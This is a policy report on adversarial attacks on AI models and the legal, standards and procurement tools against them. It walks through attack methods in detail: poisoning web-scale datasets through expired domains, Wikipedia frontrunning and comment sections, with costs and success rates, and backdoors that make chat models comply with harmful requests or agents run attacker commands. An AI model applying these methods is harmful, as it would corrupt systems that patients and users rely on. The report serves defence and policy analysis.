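# Policy tools for protecting AI training data and models against adversarial attacks

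## The attacks, and the means governments have against them

An AI model is a program that its developer builds from examples instead of writing rule by rule. The developer first gathers training data, which is everything the model learns from, both in the initial broad training (pre-training) and in any later, narrower training (fine-tuning). A learning algorithm then adjusts the model weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model's answers fit the examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

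Building software this way creates weaknesses that conventional programs lack. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) sorts attacks on hospital AI into poisoning (corrupting the training examples), evasion (misleading the finished model with doctored inputs) and extraction (using the model's answers to copy it). Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Governments can respond with product laws, standards, advice, purchasing conditions and penalties. Which of these helps depends a good deal on when in a model's life the attack occurs.

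### One model, from first scan to daily use

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) presents a hypothetical model used across a hospital network to look for early lung cancer on chest images.

The model's development begins with data collection. Hospitals contribute images from their picture archives, the networked systems that store and transmit scans, and the developer may add public collections. Anyone who can add or relabel these images can attempt data poisoning, which means placing or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In the scenario, an insider slips about 250 manipulated images into a set of one million. The insider needs no access to code or training servers, because a radiology technician's ordinary duties provide enough access. The model then misses early cancers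 in certain demographic groups. Because the misses resemble familiar health disparities, nobody is alarmed, and a retrospective review finds the cause only years later. This is a projection that Abtahi and colleagues base on 41 security studies, not an actual incident.

Poisoned training data can damage a model in several ways. An attacker who wants the model withdrawn can make it less accurate overall, though routine accuracy checks usually expose this. A targeted attack changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small bright square in the corner of a scan. On every other scan, the model performs normally and passes its tests. An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without falsifying a diagnosis. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on a classifier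 of pathology images that uses 50 crafted samples and needs no control over the labels.

In model poisoning, an attacker with access to the weights or code during training plants misbehaviour in the model without touching the data. This is a particular concern in federated learning, where, for example, hospitals train on their own scans and send only weight updates to a central server, because one compromised hospital can send doctored updates. It is also a concern when a developer starts from someone else's pre-trained model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a public repository, in early 2024. Those files carried ordinary malware that could run when a user loaded them.

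Once the model is finished, an attacker can steal the file that holds its weights, which is called weight theft. The attacker might break into the developer's storage, recruit an employee, or copy the file from a hospital server that runs the product. Releasing the model to more sites creates more copies to guard.

The remaining attacks happen while a model is in daily use. In evasion, an attacker changes an input so that the model gives a wrong result. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change to a scan can be too faint for a radiologist to see. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) links the danger to the digitisation of radiology, since scans that hospitals store and send electronically can be manipulated on the way. An attacker might want to make a fraudulent insurance claim or keep automated screening from flagging a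 scan, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which discusses a 2019 study of medical AI by Finlayson and colleagues.

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it, without access to its files. A rival with a customer account could submit many thousands of scans, record the answers and train a competing model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is distillation, a normal technique that developers use on their own models. It becomes model extraction when the first model's owner has not given permission.

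Finally, an attacker may attempt training-data recovery, which means working out some or all of a model's training data from the model itself. In the simplest version, the attacker tests whether one particular record was in the training set. Models tend to fit examples they have seen more closely than new ones, so an unusually good fit indicates that the record was included. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis.

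### The NIST taxonomy

The most developed common vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. NIST released this edition on 24 March 2025 and planned to update it every year, but as of December 2026 its catalogue entry shows no newer edition.

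The taxonomy groups attacks by three basic goals. An attack on availability keeps others from getting timely, reliable service, for instance through poisoning that ruins the scan reader's accuracy or inputs that make it run very slowly. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the answer the attacker wants, as evasion and backdoors do. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, whether about patients or about the model itself, so model extraction counts as a privacy attack.

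Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only submit inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but defenders use it to test against the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, use their full knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and then try those examples on the real target, where they often still work. Extraction and weight theft therefore not only reduce the owner's sales but also give the attacker a white-box view for preparing evasion attacks.

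The attacker's access determines which attacks are possible. Poisoning requires some control over the training data, the model or its code. Evasion requires control over the deployed model's inputs. Extraction and most forms of training-data recovery require only the ability to query the model. Backdoors planted through data are unusual because the attacker needs access both during training, to teach the model the trigger, and after deployment, to present it. A hospital that guards its incoming scans therefore gains some protection even from an undiscovered backdoor, unless the trigger occurs in ordinary scans.

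Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive and generative AI separately. The scan reader is predictive because it assigns an image to a category. If the hospital adds a language model that drafts the written report from the image and the patient's notes, that model would be generative because it produces new content. Poisoning and extraction threaten it too, but it has an additional weakness in that it receives instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence hidden in a referral letter can therefore act as a command, which is called indirect prompt injection. Attackers of generative systems can also have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

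The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves conventional break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. It therefore includes copying a model through queries but not stealing its weights from a server. A rule based only on the NIST list would not cover weight theft.

That omission would be serious if Smith and Ingram, both of Sandia National Laboratories, are right that attackers who already have access to a network often find conventional methods more practical than mathematical ones. Some field evidence supports their view. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. The study covers only one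 product, but it suggests that laboratory attacks are a poor guide to what criminals do.

### Why a patch does not repair a model

Engineers can usually fix a security flaw in an ordinary program by correcting the faulty code and sending out an update. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts this with AI, where many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade and made little progress. The difference is one of degree, since some long-lived flaws in conventional software can't be patched either.

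When a model that reads medical scans is poisoned, the false association is spread through the same weights that let it recognise tumours, so the developer cannot correct it by fixing a line of code. Abtahi and colleagues point out that standard validation cannot tell the resulting errors from natural ones. To repair the model, the developer would have to find a few hundred bad images among a million, remove them and train again. Adjusting the weights directly takes less work but is less certain to succeed. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

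Evasion may not depend on bad training data. One explanation, which Vassilev and colleagues mention, is that a model trained on untampered images relies partly on patterns that predict well but mean nothing to a human viewer, and small changes can disturb those patterns. Developers can train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images, a serious drawback in cancer screening, and it does not fully prevent evasion. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes earlier findings that chest X-ray models remained partly susceptible after it. Extraction is even harder to prevent, because attackers copy the model's abilities from the same answers that customers pay for.

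*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, found that 82% of them had no disclosure policy specific to AI. It also raises the questions of who would receive such a report and how a data scientist would "patch" the flaw by retraining.

Updates still matter for everything around the model, such as the picture archive, the software libraries and the code that loads the weights file. But a rule that only orders a company to remove known vulnerabilities fits that surrounding code much better than the model. For the model itself, regulators have to look at conduct, such as who may add training data and which tests come before release. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites a 2019 roadmap by Wiens and colleagues that takes this approach, making adversarial testing a condition of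 clinical use without requiring every model to withstand the strongest known attack.

### The policy instruments

Seven kinds of instrument are available. They differ in who carries the burden and in what happens when someone fails to act.

| Instrument | Who must act | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding product requirement | The maker, and sometimes the importer or user | A regulator, or an assessor it recognises | Refusal of market access, recall, fines |
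| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract makes it compulsory | An auditor or test laboratory | Loss of a certificate; legal penalties only through the law or contract |
| Official guidance | Nobody; the reader decides | Often nobody; a regulator may compare an application with it | No direct penalty, though questions and delay may follow |
| Condition in public procurement | The supplier that wants the contract | The public buyer | Rejection of the bid, withheld payment, termination |
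| Reporting duty | The maker or operator that learns of an incident | The authority that receives reports | Penalties for silence or delay |
| Private-law claim | The defendant owes the duty; the injured party must sue | A court | Damages, or an order to stop |
| Sanctions and export controls | Everyone under the state's jurisdiction; for exports, the exporter | Finance, trade and customs authorities | Fines, prison, loss of trading rights |

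In the United States, several of these would apply to the scan reader at once. Its maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, places a binding requirement on makers of "cyber devices" to submit cybersecurity information with their applications. According to the American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023), these include devices or software that can connect to the internet and be vulnerable to cyber threats. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains that the FDA can refuse authorisation on cybersecurity grounds alone, and that failing to maintain the necessary processes is itself a prohibited act. The EU AI Act is the same kind of instrument.

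Guidance sets out how an authority thinks companies should act, but it does not bind them. The FDA's final cybersecurity guidance (2026) describes what it contains as recommendations, including the parts on section 524B. Companies still have good reason to follow them, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises, because the FDA also decides on their applications. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 covers AI in more detail. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats the draft addresses. The draft had not been finalized when Blue Goat Cyber, a device-security firm, reviewed it in October 2026, so the FDA's most specific guidance on AI attacks carries less legal weight than its final cybersecurity guidance.

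"Guidance" can also mean advice without legal force. Vassilev and colleagues offer theirs as a voluntary technical reference and state that it creates no legal requirement or defence. Private bodies issue guidance too, such as a November 2025 document from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations. No regulator backs the document, which *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites as calling for dedicated defences against model poisoning and adversarial attacks.

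A technical standard is a specification, usually written by a standards body whose members include companies and other experts. It gives engineers more detail than a statute can, but it is not legally binding on its own. AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, has published CR515:2025, a document on threat modelling for machine-learning devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* discusses it alongside the statute and the FDA's guidance.

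A legislature or regulator can make an optional standard mandatory by writing it into law. ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at medical device makers, was optional under US law until the FDA's new quality regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and required device makers to comply with it. The agency reissued its cybersecurity guidance two days later to match the regulation, according to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

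Reporting duties work only after somebody notices a problem. The FDA reminds makers of AI-enabled devices that existing regulations require them to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A poisoned scan reader could go unreported for a long time, because each missed cancer looks like an ordinary diagnostic error. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years where privacy rules limit comparison between hospitals.

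Procurement conditions can be stricter than the general law. For example, a public hospital may refuse to buy a scan reader if its maker cannot document the training data. These conditions bind only suppliers that want the contract, and the buyer needs enough expertise to check the supplier's claims. In the United States, the government can also sue over a false assurance. The law firm Morgan Lewis connects the device rules with the False Claims Act, which penalises those who knowingly submit false claims for public money.

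Private-law claims involve no inspector. A developer might sue a rival that copied its model for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets, and a patient might sue over a missed tumour. Each claimant has to identify the culprit and prove the case from little more than query logs or a pattern of errors.

Sanctions and export controls can apply to people and companies that a product regulator doesn't supervise. A sanction can forbid everyone in a country to deal with a named attacker or front company. An export control requires sellers to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, and a government could add model weights to that list. Neither can clean a dataset or retrieve a stolen file, and a government must identify a particular attacker before it can sanction them.

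## Poisoned training data, and records of where data came from

In the hospital scenario, the person who poisoned the scan reader worked at the hospital. A model trained on web data has far more possible poisoners, because anyone who can publish or edit a page might reach its training data. Hundreds of papers have examined what poison does once it is inside a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker would get it there in the first place, and found two cheap ways.

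### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Maintainers of large image datasets usually publish a list of web addresses with captions rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. Each user then downloads the images separately. LAION-400M, a popular dataset, lists roughly 400 million image addresses.

Although the published list stays the same, the pictures at its addresses may change. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and later users receive another. They estimated that $60 a year, at 2023 prices, would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

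The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list. To test whether changing only the pictures would work, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of them in their own copy of the dataset, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen target picture 60% of the time. A second version of the attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a particular picture as obscene, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

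Older lists of image URLs contain more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. The dataset had taken almost a year to collect, and some of the domains added early on had expired before its release.

Carlini and colleagues also bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then checked two of the datasets for earlier attacks of this kind and found none. The only suspicious domain in the smaller dataset belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

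Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, called frontrunning. The site forbids automated crawling of its live pages and instead offers complete copies for download, which it made twice a month for the English edition. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a copy. But the copying software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. An edit made just before that moment stays in the copy for good, even if an editor soon reverts it on the live site.

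They estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, though account bans and limits on editing rates would probably keep a real attacker well below that. Of the 35 smaller language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the figure for the most exposed was 25.3%.

Wikipedia is a small part of what language models read, however. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They examined a broader way in, the comment sections of ordinary websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many training corpora, they found comments on 3.4%. They replaced real comments with poison in their own copies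 of the pages and ran the copies through standard processing. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplied together, these give the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, a modest job for automated software.

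This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so their figures leave out defences against bots that a saved page doesn't show. They also tested only one set of filters. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the experiments that produced the figure of 250 were many times longer. The same analysis found that poison in automated advertisements would not reach a corpus like this, because the version of the page that Common Crawl stores doesn't include the advertisement's text.

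### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models were better protected, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to add proportionally more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports what were then the largest experiments on poisoned pre-training. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

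The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). Each model read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, they added runs with half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

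Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

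The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones but were no harder to poison.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed to poison 0.1% of the dataset, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents.

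Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

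The claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data therefore has better support than the specific figure of 250. That figure applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. The researchers trained no model above 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not check whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The poisoned share does seem to matter for damage to a model's general quality, as opposed to a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that this damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned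 fraction.

Two studies from 2026 got different results when testing whether backdoors survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

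These results took about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried the weaker trigger with 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the total in Souly's 250 long documents. The effect remained after all the clean training, but on only 1.4% of prompts and in a single run. It therefore looks much harder to plant a harmful action that lasts into the finished product than to make a raw model produce gibberish.

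Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to plant a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, rather than an action set off by a trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of favouring the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the rate fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

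The two results may be compatible. Clean fine-tuning trains a model to answer ordinary questions, which could remove a general bias, but it would have no chance to correct the model's response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Neither team tested this explanation. Either way, a developer who buys or downloads a raw model can't assume that further training on clean data will remove a backdoor.

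### Which attack each countermeasure stops

The most detailed official response to these attacks is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It gives advice, mainly to organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It cites the findings of Carlini and colleagues and matches countermeasures to them. The table lists its main measures for each of the three routes from the web and for tampering with data that a developer has already collected.

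| Measure | Picture swapped at an expired domain | Edit just before a snapshot | Poisoned comment on an ordinary page | Tampering after collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash taken at curation and checked at download | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Exposes changes to hashed files |
| Random order or delay in snapshots | No effect | Stops most | No effect | No effect |
| Signed revisions | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops people without a valid key |
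| Append-only record | No effect | No effect | No effect | Shows what changed and when |
| Certification by the supplier | Only if the supplier checks | Only if the supplier checks | Only if the supplier checks | Only up to delivery |
| Trusting only what many sites agree on | Makes it costlier | Makes it costlier | Makes it costlier | No effect |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of a picture produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches a given code. The curator of a dataset computes each picture's hash when collecting it and publishes the hash next to the picture's web address. A user's software computes the hash again after downloading the picture and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. If an attacker takes over an expired domain and replaces a picture,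 this check detects the change.

Carlini and colleagues proposed this to the maintainers of the datasets they studied, and the maintainers of six, including LAION-400M, began publishing hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular downloading tool. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still came without hashes. Two older face datasets did include hashes, but most download scripts written for those datasets did not check them.

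The check also discards a lot of harmless material. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep most of these, but attackers can craft pictures that fool such hashes. A user who wants complete protection from split-view poisoning may therefore lose more than half of the surviving data.

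The hash does not protect against poisoning that happened before the curator computed it. If the picture was already poisoned, the hash guarantees that every later user receives the same poisoned picture. The same is true of a Wikipedia copy with a malicious edit in it, and of the scan reader's training set if the technician added the 250 manipulated images before anybody computed a hash.

Only the site that makes the copies can defend against frontrunning, because the defense is to change when articles are copied or released. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer tell when to edit a given article. Carlini and colleagues calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. The site could also hold the copy back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing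 it. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The NSA recommends both methods but notes that neither helps against subtle edits that look fine to a human reviewer.

The guidance is less useful for general web crawls. Nobody vetted an original version of these pages, so there is nothing trustworthy to hash, and pages change all the time for innocent reasons. The NSA suggests accepting a piece of information only when it appears on many separate sites, for example when the same caption accompanies a picture on many of them. That makes an attack harder, but it would also exclude anything published on only one site, which is a good part of what makes the web useful for training. The NSA says organisations that cannot vet crawled data themselves should not use such data until better safeguards exist.

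The remaining measures protect data after a developer has collected it. In a digital signature scheme, a person signs data with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The NSA wants the original data signed, and every later revision signed by whoever made it. An intruder without a key can still alter a file, but the signature will no longer match it.

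Signatures are most useful with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. Under the NSA's scheme, a developer who crops or relabels a picture stores the edited version as a new entry and documents the change. Software checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data.

Neither would have kept the technician's images out of the scan reader's training data, because the technician was allowed to add scans and would have signed them with a valid key. But the records would help years later, when the missed cancers were discovered. Investigators could find everything the technician's account had contributed, remove it and retrain the scan reader. Provenance records are therefore mostly useful for repairing models and for deterring insiders who know that their name is on each entry.

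Certification moves the duty to the supplier. The NSA advises buyers to consider demanding a formal statement that a dataset or model is free of *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign this while selling poisoned data it never noticed. The statement still has some value, because a court or regulator can later examine it and because having to sign it gives the supplier a reason to check the data.

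Later research undermines the NSA's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when these are few. Five months after that suggestion, Souly and colleagues found that a small fixed number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean data surrounded them. Training on clean data *after* the poison did weaken the backdoor, so the order may matter, but developers can't control that order if they don't know where the poison is. Careful sampling of the data before training is a separate defence, but it is difficult when the poison is 250 documents among hundreds of millions.

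### Models that come from somebody else

Many developers download a finished model and adapt it without ever seeing the original training data, so they inherit the effects of any poisoned data its makers let in. They also risk running malicious code, because some common file formats for model weights can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, as with the malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024.

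In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two more models on Hugging Face with hidden code that connected the user's computer to a machine under the attacker's control. The site's scanner did not flag the files because they were malformed in a way it could not handle. Hugging Face removed the models after the firm reported them. The attack used the model files only to deliver malicious code and did not depend on machine learning as such. File formats that store only numbers prevent this kind of attack, so a rule against code in model files is one of the cheaper measures a buyer can adopt. However, these formats do not protect against a backdoor in the model's weights.

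Model signing applies the signature scheme described above to the weights. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the set of hashes. Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the developer's public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025.

Signing a model protects users against an attacker who breaks into a repository and replaces a good model with a bad one, or who tampers with the model on its way to the user. It can also expose an impostor who uploads a model under a name resembling a famous company's, as long as the user knows which key to expect. But anyone can create a key, so a malicious developer can validly sign a malicious model. An honest developer can also unknowingly sign a model that acquired a backdoor during pre-training. For that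 case, the NSA relies on assurances from the model's maker. It says the maker should disclose the sources of its data and certify that they contained nothing known to be compromised, and that buyers should be cautious with models that lack these assurances.

### AI bills of materials

Assurances are easier to use when they come in a standard form. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, which security teams use to quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials extends the list to datasets and models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in 2023 that such lists should cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

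The G7 countries agreed on the contents in two steps. Their cybersecurity agencies first set out the concept in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Germany's BSI and its partners. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) listed minimum elements in seven groups, which cover the bill itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security properties and performance. The document is voluntary and states that it creates no requirements.

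Several elements of the bill of materials help counter the attacks in this section. The bill should give a hash of the model file and name the method used to compute it, so that a hospital can confirm it is running the version its supplier listed. It should also describe the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it was fine-tuned or distilled from. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, the owner of any product with that model in its lineage can then find out in an afternoon that the product may be affected. Whoever writes the bill should sign it digitally, to show who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since.

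The signature doesn't make the list correct or complete. The list's author need not be the company that built the system, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lets the author enter a version number as unknown if the producer hasn't supplied one. No format solves the problem of scale, either. An accurate entry for a Common Crawl release would cover billions of pages without helping anyone find 250 bad ones. A buyer can use a bill of materials to see which products share a component, but someone else has to find out that the component is bad.

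India has taken a similar path. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, added AI bills of materials to its technical guidelines in July 2025, alongside those for ordinary software, hardware and cryptography. A year later it co-authored CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which sets a common baseline for all software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) explains that this text replaces an American one from 2021 and also applies to AI software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version (2026) adds that AI systems may need elements beyond the baseline, and the G7 list is an obvious candidate.

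### Who can afford these measures

Computing a hash takes almost no processing power compared with training a model, but a developer who checks hashes strictly can lose more than half of an ageing picture dataset. The alternative is to store a private copy at the outset, which takes several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, a five-billion-picture successor to LAION-400M. A large company can easily afford this, but a university group often can't, and may not have the right to keep the pictures anyway.

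The full programme of signatures, logs and certificates is practical for a developer with a limited number of known contributors. A hospital network with a million scans knows which machine made each one and who handled it, and could sign every scan when it enters the archive. This would require some staff time and careful handling of the signing keys. For models trained on such data, a regulator could reasonably expect most of what the NSA recommends.

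A model trained on the open web, however, has too much training data for people to check, whoever builds it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 6,500 working years to read the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues gave their largest models, and commercial developers use much more. Even the richest company has to rely on automated filters, and Hu and colleagues point out that these would have to catch nearly every poisoned document to be useful. Some of their own poisoned documents looked like ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to detect. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. Such checks work whether or not the developer finds the poison.

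Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which can remove some poisoned data by accident. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned text, the rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the false claims in ordinary language kept their meaning.

Developers working in smaller languages are the most vulnerable. Those languages have less text, so the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of it, and their Wikipedia editions tend to be easier to frontrun. Projects that publish their data and filters are also vulnerable, because attackers can test their attacks on the exact software those projects use.

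The cheapest way to protect all of them is through a few organisations that don't train models. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other major open corpora, so if it marked or removed comments, every project that builds on it would benefit. WordPress, a program for running websites, ran 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found. In their tests, a standard installation set to allow anonymous comments accepted automated posts without a login. Requiring a login would close many of those pages to anonymous bots, but it would also inconvenience the people who comment there.

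## Inspecting training data and models for poison

Provenance records show who supplied a document, but someone still has to check whether the document is bad. China has the most detailed official rules for inspecting training data. Its standards specify how much of the data a developer must sample, what share of the sample may fail, and who may label the data. The officials and companies that drafted the standards mainly wanted to keep illegal content out of chatbots, but the figures they set also show how much this kind of inspection can do against poisoning.

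### Filing a service with the regulator

*A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) describes a layered system, in which government departments have added rules for particular kinds of AI service on top of general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The first of these rules, in March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank news feeds. If such an algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file it with the authorities and assess its security. In July 2023, seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

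The Interim Measures apply a similar test. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), providers must file through their local cyberspace office if a service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". Inspection therefore depends on a service's influence on the public, which has little to do with the harm a poisoned model could cause. A public chatbot that answers medical questions would probably have to file, but the hospital scan reader probably would not, since it generates no content and only staff use it.

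The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes the totals about every two months. Its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) counts 1,245 services filed nationally by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so it grew by two-thirds in ten months.

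Another 955 applications had completed local registration, which is for products that call an already filed model through a programming interface. Once live, an application has to show the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses. If someone finds a backdoor in a filed model, the regulator can quickly work out which products depend on it. But a backdoor that gets past one inspection reaches every application built on that model.

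### What the standards require

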